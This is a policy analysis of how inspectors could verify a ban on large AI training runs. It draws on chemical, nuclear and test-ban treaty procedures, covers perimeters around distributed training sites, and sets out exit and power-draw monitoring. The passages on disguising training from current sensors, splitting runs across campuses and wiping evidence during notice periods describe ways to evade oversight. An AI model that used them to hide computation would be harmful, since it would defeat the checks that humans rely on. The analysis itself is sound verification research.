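The bulletin's figure of 39 hours creates a similar confusion. Its timetable has inspectors entering some declared facilities 39 hours after landing, assuming the two sides have agreed on an alternative perimeter. That is 51 hours after the notice. The 39 hours in the table above are counted from the notice, so a drafter who confuses the two figures will be off by 12 hours.

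During the 72-hour wait at the fence, inspectors watching a data center's gates can make it hard for the operator to truck the chips away. But the operator still has time to overwrite its hard drives and unplug its outside cables, and a perimeter does nothing to stop this. An AI agreement that kept the 72-hour wait would also need to require the operator to preserve the data and keep the cables connected.

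### When the two sides never agree

If there is still no agreement after the 72 hours, the state's alternative becomes the final perimeter. But the treaty requires access within the requested perimeter as well as the final one, so the inspectors can still ask to see everything the accuser wanted inspected, plus the extra ground the state has added. They have the same 84 hours to cover both.

The state must also open the outer area early enough for the team to be inside the inner one by hour 108. If the perimeter talks last until the final minute, the state should in theory open both areas at once. The state and the team negotiate access to particular rooms separately, under managed access, and a state can concede the whole perimeter and still refuse to open a room.

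Agreeing early doesn't necessarily get the inspectors in sooner. In Tucker's hypothetical case, the state offered an alternative perimeter 16 hours after the first inspectors landed. The OPCW accepted it an hour later, asking only that the line move from one bank of a river to the other. The state then kept the team at the airport until the remaining inspectors and the equipment had arrived, and agreed to the change at hour 28, four hours after airport talks should have ended. The inspectors reached the site at hour 33 and had finished their briefing by hour 36. The state told them they could enter at hour 108.

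The inspectors spent three days outside a perimeter that nobody disputed. The case is invented, but the experts thought the legal question behind it was real. According to Tucker, the US Defense Department considers the 108 hours an absolute right, and others dispute this. The treaty's wording favors the critics, since it requires access "as soon as possible" and sets 108 hours only as the deadline. But the inspectors have no way to compel earlier access.

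### Protection from fishing, or time to hide

States have good reason to want some say over the perimeter. The CWC doesn't set a standard of evidence for a request, so a concern about a violation is enough. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, in a version current as of April 2026, states that a request can cover any facility or location. A rival could therefore use a weak accusation to look around a weapons laboratory or a chip designer's offices. Because the accuser must specify a perimeter in advance, inspectors can't extend their search to a neighboring building if they see something interesting there.

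An honest state may also need the time. Tucker's experts pointed out that officials might have to find out who owns a site, find a good map and protect secrets unrelated to the accusation. A large data center holds many customers' files, so its operator would reasonably want to know before the inspectors arrived which halls they could enter.

But a violator can give the same reasons. It also gains from holding out under the rules, because the perimeter it proposed becomes final if the talks fail. The inspectors can only decide whether a better perimeter is worth a longer wait, and the violator benefits from the wait whichever perimeter they end up with.

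Some evidence suggests that states need less of this protection than they claim. Britain held a series of trial challenge inspections at government sites, largely to learn how to protect national security information. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, told Tucker's workshop that no building had proved so sensitive that the hosts couldn't provide some form of access. He added that careful preparation was essential. A friendly trial is easier to handle than a real accusation, but his experience suggests that most secrets can be protected room by room, without moving the perimeter.

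A drafter could keep the protection and remove the reward by reversing the default, so that the requested perimeter would become final if the two sides failed to agree within a few hours. An accuser could then insist on an unreasonably large area, so the agreement would need to limit the perimeter's size. The 10-meter rule and managed access would continue to protect individual buildings.

### Inspection areas under the test ban treaty

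The CTBT does limit the size of the inspection area, to the 1,000 square kilometers mentioned earlier. According to the treaty analysis on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website, the area must also be continuous, and no straight line across it may exceed 50 kilometers. A circle of the maximum size has a radius of about 18 kilometers, so it would contain the explosion if inspectors knew the location to within that distance. A long, thin area would reach the 50-kilometer limit before it reached 1,000 square kilometers.

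The 700-acre chemical complex in Tucker's case covers less than three square kilometers. A full CTBT area is about 350 times larger, but drawing it takes much less argument. The accuser proposes the boundaries in its request. Under the text published by the CTBTO, the director-general then fixes them in the inspection mandate after consulting the accuser and considering other available technical information. The inspected state can point out places it thinks are irrelevant and can restrict access to sensitive ones, but it has no right to offer an alternative perimeter. The boundary is settled before the team lands, and the team may use its own position-finding equipment to check that its hosts have taken it to the right area.

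Inspectors would rarely need an area this large for a data center, because an accuser with a satellite picture of the building can give its coordinates. A large area could help if the evidence were vaguer, such as an unexplained electrical load somewhere in an industrial district. But the inspectors would then pass many unrelated factories and offices, and a state would probably want much tighter limits on what they could do there than in a search of empty desert.

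### The IAEA's sites and locations

The IAEA mostly avoids perimeter disputes because the state draws the perimeter long before anyone is suspicious. Under the Additional Protocol, the "site" that a state marks out in a nuclear facility's design information must include certain buildings beside the facility, such as waste stores, that provide or use essential services. The state sends the agency a map of each site and a description of every building on it, so inspectors who ask to see one of those buildings don't have to negotiate whether it belongs to the site.

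The protocol uses "location" more loosely, for places outside these sites, such as a mine or a factory that makes centrifuge parts, and doesn't define a perimeter for them. The IAEA can also name a location that the state never declared and ask to take environmental samples there. If the state can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency without delay at adjacent locations or by other means. This avoids days of argument about a perimeter, but the inspectors may end up sampling next door. Those samples can still reveal something about enrichment because dust drifts between buildings, but inspectors would learn very little about a data center's chips by visiting the building beside it.

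| Procedure | Who draws the boundary | When it becomes final | Can the inspected state change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC, undeclared site | Accuser, then possibly the state | Up to 108 hours after landing | Yes, by enlarging it |
| CWC, most declared facilities | State, in its declaration | Before the request | It can agree to a smaller area |
| CTBT | Accuser proposes, director-general decides | Before the team lands | No, though it can restrict access inside |
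| Additional Protocol, site | State, in its design information | Before the request | Not needed, since it drew the line |
| Additional Protocol, location | No formal perimeter | When the IAEA names the place | At undeclared places, it may offer somewhere adjacent if it can't give access |

Declared data centers could follow the IAEA's approach. Each operator would register a map showing every hall, loading dock, substation, cooling plant and cable entrance, and inspectors would check it on an ordinary visit. The substation and cooling plant would matter because they are hard to remove and indicate how many chips the site could support. An operator could still leave out a building across the road, so inspectors would need the right to question the map before anyone made an accusation.

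An undeclared data center has no registered map, so the CWC's rules are the best starting point for drawing its perimeter. If the requested perimeter became final two hours after the inspectors landed, and they then spent five hours driving and three in the briefing, they would enter the site ten hours after landing. With notice given 12 hours before landing, they would enter 22 hours after notice instead of 120.

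## Drawing the perimeter around networked AI compute

Even a perimeter settled within two hours of the inspectors' landing encloses only one place, but a training run can use chips in several buildings or regions and store its checkpoints elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. One building can also hold the chips of many customers when only one of them is under suspicion.

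A chemical plant's reactors and tanks stand close together because materials have to flow between them. Chips exchange only data, so how far apart they can be depends on how much data a run has to move and how fast.

### How far apart the chips can be

In ordinary training, all the chips work on the same set of weights and pool their corrections after every small step. Data centers use links of 400 billion bits a second or more for this traffic. In low-communication training, each site keeps its own full copy of the model, trains it for many steps on its own share of the data, and only then exchanges results with the others. The best-known method is DiLoCo. If *M* sites start a round with the weights θ, and site *m* finishes with θₘ, they calculate the average change:

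Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

The sites use Δ to update the shared weights and start the next round from the updated weights. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by 99%. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) says such methods could in theory train large models over links slower than 100 megabits per second, which many homes have.

Google has already trained models across several data centers, including Gemini 1 and 1.5, as Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024. Dedicated fiber could allow this on a much larger scale. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who concluded that developers could link very large data centers to get around the limits of local power grids. In their example, 4,800 kilometers of fiber connect 23 sites that draw 10 gigawatts in total, or about 435 megawatts each. The design is hypothetical, but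 it shows how large an area one training run could cover.

The largest published low-communication training run by May 2026 was Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights that took 4.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Meta used about 80 times as many for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Covenant-72B's training lost little efficiency from being spread out, with its chips computing 94.5% of the time. Its developers compressed the exchanged data 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

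Larger runs would probably lose more efficiency. Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ operations over links of 100 million bits a second would cost about three times as much as the same run in one cluster. This estimate is an extrapolation from experiments with at most 16 copies of models with at most 16 billion weights. A state that badly wanted a forbidden model might accept that cost, but it would also need more chips, so inspectors would have more to find.

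### When one campus drops out

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a way to keep a training run going when part of it fails. Earlier versions of DiLoCo made every group of chips wait for the slowest. In the new version, a central program waits only until a minimum number of groups have reported, and leaves the others out of that round. A group that comes back online receives the current weights and continues training.

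In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, the chips did useful work 40% of the time when they trained as a single group and 86% of the time when they were divided into 16 groups. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips. Still, the simulated results give developers a good commercial reason to divide their runs, so inspectors shouldn't treat a divided run as evidence of cheating.

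If an operator using this method shuts down one campus because inspectors have arrived, the shutdown affects the run much as a hardware failure would, and the other campuses go on training. Suppose inspectors visit three equal campuses one after another, for 84 hours each. The run continues throughout and loses a total of 3.5 days of full-scale computing, no more than if all three campuses had paused together for 84 hours.

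The method helps inspectors in one respect, because each group keeps a full copy of the model. A team that secures a single campus in time may therefore find the whole model there.

### Four kinds of boundary

A drafter could define the inspection perimeter by a site's buildings, its power supply, its network links or the computing job. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Boundary | Who could draw it | What falls outside it | Innocent activity inside it | Time to establish |
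|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical: buildings and racks | The accuser, from satellite pictures, or the state, from its declaration | Linked sites, remote storage, staff abroad | Other tenants' work | None if the state has registered the site, up to 108 hours after landing under the CWC |
| Electrical: everything behind a substation or meter | The power company or grid regulator | Sites with their own generators, storage and staff elsewhere | Factories, offices, scientific computing | A day with the power company's help, weeks without it |
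| Network: everything behind given fiber links | The network operator or telecoms regulator | Sites connected only through the public internet | Backups and other customers' traffic | Days for dedicated links, if the operator's maps are accurate |
| Logical: a job, account or customer | The cloud provider or the developer | Other providers, privately owned chips, accounts in other names | The customer's permitted work | Minutes to search one provider's records, weeks to check several providers |

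Inspectors can see and guard a physical boundary without anyone's help. For the other three, they need records that belong to someone else.

An electrical boundary helps find halls that a fence leaves out, because one substation may supply buildings on both sides of a road. But it reveals little about what the buildings do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Small clusters are also hard to pick out. At the 2 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 5,000 chips draw 10 megawatts, which is 5% of the load of a 100,000-chip campus and no more than a factory might use.

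A network boundary works best where the operator has its own fiber, because inspectors who find a cable in a suspect hall can ask where it goes. This doesn't work for sites that communicate through the public internet, where almost every computer is connected to every other. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would probably be ineffective, because most of it is encrypted and the volumes would be unremarkable.

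Drafters could also create a network boundary in advance by adopting the speed limit that Scher and Thiergart propose for connections between small groups of chips. Low-communication training makes this harder, because the limit would have to be much lower than for ordinary training but still high enough for the chips to process users' queries.

Only the logical boundary can follow a run from site to site or separate two customers in the same hall. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected, because they need this for billing. Ansari rates such records as usable now. But each company has records only of its own customers, and a customer can split its work among several companies or use its own hardware. Ansari also reports that software has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but under cooperative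 conditions. Nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate disguise, and its accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

The suspect may also supply the records that inspectors rely on. Under what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets inspectors check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. Even a small gap can be enough for a violation. If 1% of the time on 100,000 H100 chips is unexplained, that is equivalent to the full time of 1,000 chips, which can perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days at 40% of their rated speed. Ten linked sites of 10,000 chips, each with a 1% gap, leave the same amount unexplained, so inspectors have to add up the gaps at all the linked sites instead of clearing each site separately.

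A drafter would do best to combine these boundaries for a suspected run. Customer and network records can show which sites may be involved, and inspectors can then draw a physical perimeter around each one.

### From a network to a list of addresses

Inspectors can't stand at the gate of a network, so an agreement needs a rule for turning the network into addresses. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses a chip threshold. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, and other chips count according to their speed. Chips belong to the same set if they meet any one of three tests:

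- They are physically in the same place.
- The links between separate machines add up to more than 25 billion bits a second.
- They are networked to perform work together.

Three servers with eight H100s each are a covered cluster if they are in one building. If they are in three buildings, they are covered if the links between them are fast enough. If the links are slow, they are covered only if the servers work together, which inspectors can't tell from the cables. Low-communication training needs far less than 25 billion bits a second, so this third test matters most for such runs, and it is the hardest to check.

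States would have to keep every covered cluster in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, they would submit a register of the chips' locations, the number of each type, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. They would update it at least every 90 days. If an accuser suspected one cluster, inspectors could use the register to find the addresses of the clusters connected to it. Each address would then need its own perimeter, under the distance rules for a single site. The draft also forbids states to scatter chips over so many places that nobody can monitor them all.

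Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips partly because of how long a forbidden training run would take on them. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 16 H100s would need two years to reach under favorable assumptions. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. Universities and small companies easily could, since a single rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips has about ten times the permitted computing power.

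A 2023 American executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a far higher threshold. As Ansari describes it, cloud providers had to report clusters that had both a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and network connections faster than 100 billion bits a second. The computing threshold is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s, or 6,300 times the draft's limit. A cluster with slower connections was exempt however many chips it had. An inspectorate using that definition would not have listed any 5,000-chip sites.

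A low threshold puts more sites on the list but doesn't help inspectors find undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Rahman finds that a determined developer could exceed the draft's training limit with groups of chips that each stay below the threshold, and recommends limiting each group's memory as well as its speed. A group with less memory can hold only a smaller model, so training spread across many groups would be less efficient.

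Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden or scattered chips as a separate task from accounting for known data centers. They expect decentralized training to make inspections less effective at finding undeclared clusters, but whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work. A challenge inspection is therefore better for checking a suspected group of linked sites than for discovering one.

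### Keeping AI chips apart from other computers

The draft agreement asks states to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, except for the supporting machines the chips need. In a building used only for AI, the state has fewer unrelated secrets to protect, and inspectors can question any rack whose purpose is unclear. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. The treaty kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier.

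The case for separation is stronger when the other computers are military. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may have data centers above the 16-chip threshold that have nothing to do with AI, and they may not want any monitoring there. The draft allows less physical access by foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. If a state put its commercial AI chips in the same complex, it could claim these looser rules for them too. It could also offer the base's outer fence as the alternative perimeter. Building commercial AI data centers away from bases would remove both excuses, though the armed forces' own AI clusters would still need special arrangements.

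Scher and colleagues don't consider it strictly necessary to house AI chips separately from other computers. The two often share buildings today, and moving the chips could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site, so a drafter could reasonably require separation only for new data centers. Governments may also worry that chips gathered in a few known places are easier to attack. The draft treats this vulnerability as an advantage because the threat of a strike would deter states from breaking the agreement, but a government that expected to be the target would have a reason to scatter its chips.

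Even if a building holds only AI chips, several AI companies may rent chips in the same hall, and inspectors then need the customer records to know whose racks they are looking at.

### One run on three campuses in two countries

Suppose an accuser suspects a forbidden run on 100,000 chips. Campus A has 50,000 of them and campus B has 45,000. Both campuses are in the same country and are connected by dedicated fiber. Campus C, in a second country, has the other 5,000 chips and the backup checkpoints, and is connected to the others over the internet. The engineers work from a head office near campus A.

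If the accuser filed three separate requests, the first would warn the other two campuses. One request should cover all three and contain:

1. The suspected violation, in general terms.
2. The coordinates of each campus and a requested perimeter around it.
3. The known links between the campuses, with a demand for the addresses of any other sites connected to them.
4. A preservation duty in both countries that also covers the head office and any company holding backups.
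5. One time, in Coordinated Universal Time, at which notice takes effect everywhere.

Both governments have to receive the notice at that moment. If the agreement relies on them to tell the operators, they should contact the three campuses, the head office and the backup company at the same agreed time, because an engineer at campus A could warn campus C with a phone call.

The next table shows what inspectors could lose if one campus received its notice late, after someone at another campus had warned it. It assumes that the warned campus has the faster removal crews described earlier and that nobody is watching its gates.

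| Delay | Files at the late campus | Racks left if C is late (of 70) | Racks left if A is late (of 695) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Erased | 70 | 695 |
| 6 hours | Erased | 0 | 545 |
| 24 hours | Erased | 0 | 95 |

Inspectors could lose the files at any of the campuses after a delay of ten minutes, and after six hours they would also lose all the hardware at campus C. That campus has only 5% of the chips, but it holds the backups, so it may be the worst one to notify late.

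When all sites receive notice simultaneously, an operator with more sites is less likely to erase every copy of the model. If each of three campuses has a 90% chance of erasing its copy before someone stops it, the probability that all three succeed is 0.9³, or 73%, which leaves inspectors a 27% chance of finding at least one copy. With 20 sites, that chance rises to 88%. These figures assume that each site acts independently. If one engineer at the head office can erase every copy remotely, the inspectors' chance falls to 10% or less, so the request has to cover the head office.

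The inspection teams should also arrive at their campuses at the same time. A team that reaches campus A five hours before the others gives the same warning as an early notice, so the quicker teams should wait until all are equally close to their gates. Inspecting the campuses in turn would let the operator move chips or files to one the inspectors had already left. Inspectors might also count the same chips twice and overestimate how many the operator had accounted for. Counting 1,390 racks takes about the same total effort whether they are on one campus or twenty, but twenty campuses need twenty teams at once.

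The draft agreement isn't written for linked sites. It requires access to "a suspected site" within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for an inspection, and the Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, decides by consensus. If campuses A and B were in one of these countries, that country could block the inspection there while allowing the one at campus C. The Council should therefore vote on all the linked sites together, and no inspection should start until it has approved the whole list.

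The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If each address counted as one inspection, inspecting a single run spread over 20 sites of 5,000 chips each would use up the year's allowance. Counting a group of linked sites as one inspection would avoid this, but an accuser might then add unrelated data centers to its list. Requiring evidence of a link for each address, such as an entry in the register or a shared customer account, would prevent most of this, though it would also exclude some sites the operator had secretly connected.

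## Monitoring what leaves the site

A perimeter, whether it encloses one campus or twenty, achieves little unless someone monitors what crosses it. Exit monitoring is meant to stop a state from emptying the site while inspectors are still travelling or negotiating access at the perimeter. Counting vehicles makes sense for chemical weapons, which have to leave in one, but a data center's most valuable evidence can leave through a cable or on a storage device that fits in a pocket.

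### Logs, cameras and a 50-meter strip

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (Part X, paragraphs 23 to 37) requires the inspected state to begin monitoring exits no later than 12 hours after the inspection team lands. The state must collect facts about every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter by land, air or water. It can keep traffic logs, take photographs, record video or use chemical detectors that the team supplies. It can also let one or more inspectors do the recording. When the team reaches the perimeter, the state gives the team what it has collected.

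The inspectors then take over the monitoring. They identify the exits, keep their own logs, and photograph and film the traffic. They can go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving there. If the state agrees, they can add sensors or pick vehicles at random. They do all this in the 50-meter strip outside the perimeter. The monitoring can last as long as the inspection but may not unreasonably delay the site's normal work.

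Inspectors may also check departing vehicles, under the same managed-access rules that apply to buildings. People and their personal passenger cars can leave unchecked. Inspectors have no right to search vehicles entering the site, so an operator could bring in harmless hardware to fill the racks it had emptied.

Inspectors may take air, soil and effluent samples in the strip, but can't learn anything about computing from them. A power meter would be more useful, but it isn't on the CWC's list of perimeter activities, so inspectors would probably need the state's consent to attach one. They would also be short of people, because keeping one inspector at each of three gates around the clock takes nine people in eight-hour shifts, nearly all of a ten-person team.

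### The first 48 hours

With the minimum 12 hours' notice, the state doesn't have to start recording what leaves the site until 24 hours after it learns the site's name, so trucks can leave unrecorded before then. The inspection team may take up to 36 hours after landing to reach an undeclared site, so the state's own record may be the only one until 48 hours after the state learns the site's name.

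| Hours after a 12-hour notice | Who has to record exits | Racks the faster crews could have removed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24 | Nobody | 600 of 1,389 |
| 24 to 48 | The inspected state | 1,200 of 1,389 |
| After 48 | The inspectors | They can check any further trucks |

At that rate, 60 trucks would leave a 100,000-chip site before anyone had to count them, and another 60 while only the state was counting. If the OPCW gave a day's notice, the unrecorded period would grow to 36 hours. The period is shorter if the inspectors travel quickly. In the fast journey from The Hague described earlier, they reached the fence 19 hours after the host learned the site's name, five hours before the state had to start its own record.

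The CWC lets the state choose between video and a traffic log, and an official helping to hide the racks can leave trucks out of a log. A drafter could close most of the gap by requiring video from the moment of notice. Large data centers generally have cameras at their gates already, so operators would only have to keep the recordings. An operator who switched the cameras off would have to explain the missing footage.

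### Thirteen years at a factory gate

American inspectors were already at the gate at Votkinsk, so there was no such gap. The missile treaty took effect on June 1, 1988, and they could take up their posts starting 30 days later, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. On the first day, according to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, the Americans began patrolling the 4.7-kilometer perimeter and monitoring every road vehicle and railcar that left. Their compound stood 50 yards from the main exit, beside the road and the rail line out of the plant.

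The inspectors could ignore most of the traffic because only a long vehicle could hold a missile. At the Utah plant, their Soviet counterparts checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile (Lifflander, 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*).

Inspectors at Votkinsk could not rely on length alone, because the plant still made intercontinental missiles, which the treaty permitted, and a closed railcar could hold either a permitted missile or a banned one. The Americans therefore built CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar. According to FAS, engineers did not install the X-ray source until January 1990, a year and a half after monitoring began and a month after the two governments signed a detailed agreement on equipment and procedures.

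In March 1990, a missile left the plant while the two sides were still arguing about whether CargoScan was ready, according to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*. James Baker, the US secretary of state, intervened personally. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called the disagreement a narrow technical dispute and reported that his protest was thought to be the highest-level complaint ever made about the treaty. By the end of the month, the two sides had agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns, and the scanning began. The monitoring ended on May 31, 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *The beginning of transparency through Continuous Portal Monitoring under the INF Treaty*.

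An AI inspectorate would find it harder to tell permitted from forbidden activity than inspectors did with CargoScan, because both kinds of computing use the same chips. It should also expect agreement on the instruments for doing so to take months or years, so negotiations would have to begin before any accusation.

### What counts as an exit at a data center

The next table assumes that a tray of four chips weighs about 35 kilograms and that a car can carry ten trays.

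| Route | What could leave | Inspectors' powers under the CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Freight truck | Ten racks, or 720 chips | Log, film, and check on managed terms |
| Personal car | 40 chips | Log and film only |
| Person on foot | A finished model on one pocket-sized drive | No right to check |
| Fiber link | A finished model every 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s | None |

The exemption for cars matters even for hardware. On these assumptions, 125 carloads would remove all the chips from a 5,000-chip site, and inspectors could only photograph the cars. An AI agreement should let inspectors look in the trunk of any car, which takes a minute and reveals little about the driver.

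Guards cannot detect a drive by measuring length or weight, and one person could carry the few drives needed to hold even the full training state. To find them, guards would have to search everyone who left. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar search to protect the host when an inspectorate's technicians analyze a company's files on a secure cluster. Guards whom the company trusts would check the technicians for storage devices as they leave. Baker and colleagues concede that bribery might defeat this.

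Searching people would be intrusive and would achieve very little on its own. An operator with an open fiber link doesn't need to smuggle out a drive, so inspectors would have to deal with the cables first.

### Watching the cables

Even if inspectors can't read a site's outgoing traffic, they can learn something by measuring its volume. Suppose a site only answers written questions. At ten million answers a day, averaging 4 kilobytes each, it sends out about 40 gigabytes a day. Copying out a 2-terabyte model would add 50 days' worth of traffic, which would be hard to miss. At a site that also sends out video or backups, the same 2 terabytes could pass unnoticed.

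A traffic counter would have to be running before the notice is given, since the copy takes less than three minutes. A drafter could also cap the amount of data a declared site sends out each day, though cloud companies with large customers would resist a low cap.

Network taps inside the cluster read data as it passes between servers, or possibly between individual chips, and log a random sample. Inspectors would compare the sample with what the operator's declared work should produce. This works only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap that captured all traffic between chips would also require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips. Taps further from the chips are easier to add but miss more of the traffic.

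A tap could also be used to spy on the operator or sabotage the cluster. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published designs, that the host scan the devices and take some of them apart, and that the devices stay off the internet. The inspectorate would want sealed cases that show any tampering.

All this takes time to install. A small margin of error may require one device per chip. One per rack would allow a larger margin of error but still require 1,389 devices at a 100,000-chip site. If each took half an hour to fit, ten inspectors would need 69 hours, most of an 84-hour inspection.

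### Recognizing training from its electric current

Off-chip sensors measure physical signals, such as electric current, heat or radio emissions. They don't rely on the operator's software, which could report false figures. Current is the most promising signal so far because training draws it in a recognizable pattern.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

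The researchers then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. When the software had learned from every disguise except the one being tested, it still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and an extra test raised this to at least 98%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach. Its software learned only what permitted work looks like on a particular chip and flagged everything else. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

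The monitoring software's weak point is the recording of permitted work it learns from. If inspectors leave a permitted activity out of the recording, the software will usually raise constant alarms, so they will know something is wrong. But if the operator runs some training during the recording, the software can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to make these recordings long before any accusation and be sure what the chip was doing at the time.

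Both experiments used a single chip with its own probe. A large site would need up to 100,000 probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the authority would probably have to monitor continuously on site. Operators could reasonably object, because researchers have used similar measurements to reconstruct the design of AI models. Gargiulo and Kulp found that reducing the number of readings 256-fold barely affected their results, so inspectors might be able to offer a slower and less revealing probe.

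### One meter for a whole building

A meter on the supply to a rack or a building would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests in simulation whether such a meter could still detect training. In most large runs, the chips compute, pause to exchange results, and compute again, about once a second. Because thousands of chips do this in step, the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Users' requests arrive irregularly, so answering them usually produces no such rhythm.

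The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down. A test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar that follows a drifting signal. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame *j* and frequency *k*, it calculates *L*(*k*, *j*), a logarithmic measure of how far that frequency stands out from the rest. It then finds the path of frequencies *k*₁, *k*₂, … that gives the highest score:

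*V* = (1/*N*) × [Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − λ × Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|]

*N* is the number of frames. The second sum penalizes jumps between frequencies, with a weight λ set to 1. A slowly drifting rhythm scores well because the path can follow it, while random noise forces the path to jump. The software reports training if *V* exceeds a threshold that gives false alarms in 1% of recordings.

With that threshold, the method caught at least 96% of the runs the operator made no attempt to hide. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, or about 3.4 readings a second if it filters out fast changes. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

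Only one of the eight disguises tested seriously weakened the method. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. But inspectors can watch for much longer and combine the results. For each recording, they calculate *p*, the chance that a site without the training run would score at least as high, and convert it to *e* = 1/(2√*p*). They multiply the *e* values and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A recording with *p* = 0.0002 multiplies the product by about 35, so two of these are enough to raise the alarm. One with *p* = 0.5 lowers the product, multiplying it by 0.71.

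This test flagged 44% of the disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93%.

The 96% and 87% figures come from synthetic power readings, which Kimpson and colleagues generated with a model because companies keep measurements of whole facilities secret. They took the part of the model that represents training from published research, but wrote the part for answering users themselves and have not checked it against real readings. Nobody yet knows whether these figures would hold at a real data center.

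Other equipment can also produce the rhythm that the method detects. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training, including a power controller and a regular stream of user requests. Three versions of a more elaborate classifier mislabeled every load as training in at least 97% of cases. Permitted work such as running a finished model over a large batch of documents might look similar. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw, perhaps installed to help the grid, could also weaken the signal, and inspectors would then need a meter closer to the chips.

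Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that alarms trigger inspections automatically, which would make false alarms a serious problem. If an inspectorate ran a separate one-day test at each of 50 data centers every day, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year, sending a team to an innocent site about every three weeks. The inspectorate would do better to question the operator first, while requiring it to preserve its records.

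### Why total electricity use is a weak limit

Inspectors might hope to skip the rhythm and simply compare a site's electricity use with the work it has declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing such a comparison could miss. The energy that an arithmetic operation needs depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on something else. As far as energy is concerned, the hidden work can be as large as:

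[(*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *C* + Δ*E*] / *r*ₕ

Here *C* is the number of declared operations, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest energy use of one of them, Δ*E* is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and *r*ₕ is the lowest energy use of a hidden operation. The machine must also have enough spare time to do the hidden work.

On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116% of everything the machine could have computed in the declared number format. The limit exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. One schedule actually hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions considered, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work and measure its energy use.

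If 5.9% of the computing on 100,000 H100s could escape detection by the meter, the operator could carry out 10²⁴ hidden operations, the limit in the draft superintelligence agreement, in about two days. Total electricity use is better for checking that a site has roughly as many chips as the operator declared than for detecting hidden computing.

### The meter has to come before the notice

A meter that inspectors attach when they arrive can't show what ran before then. Suppose an operator stops a forbidden run five minutes after the notice, and the inspectors connect a perfect meter at hour 48. The meter will record only harmless work, and another month of monitoring won't show what ran in the weeks before the notice.

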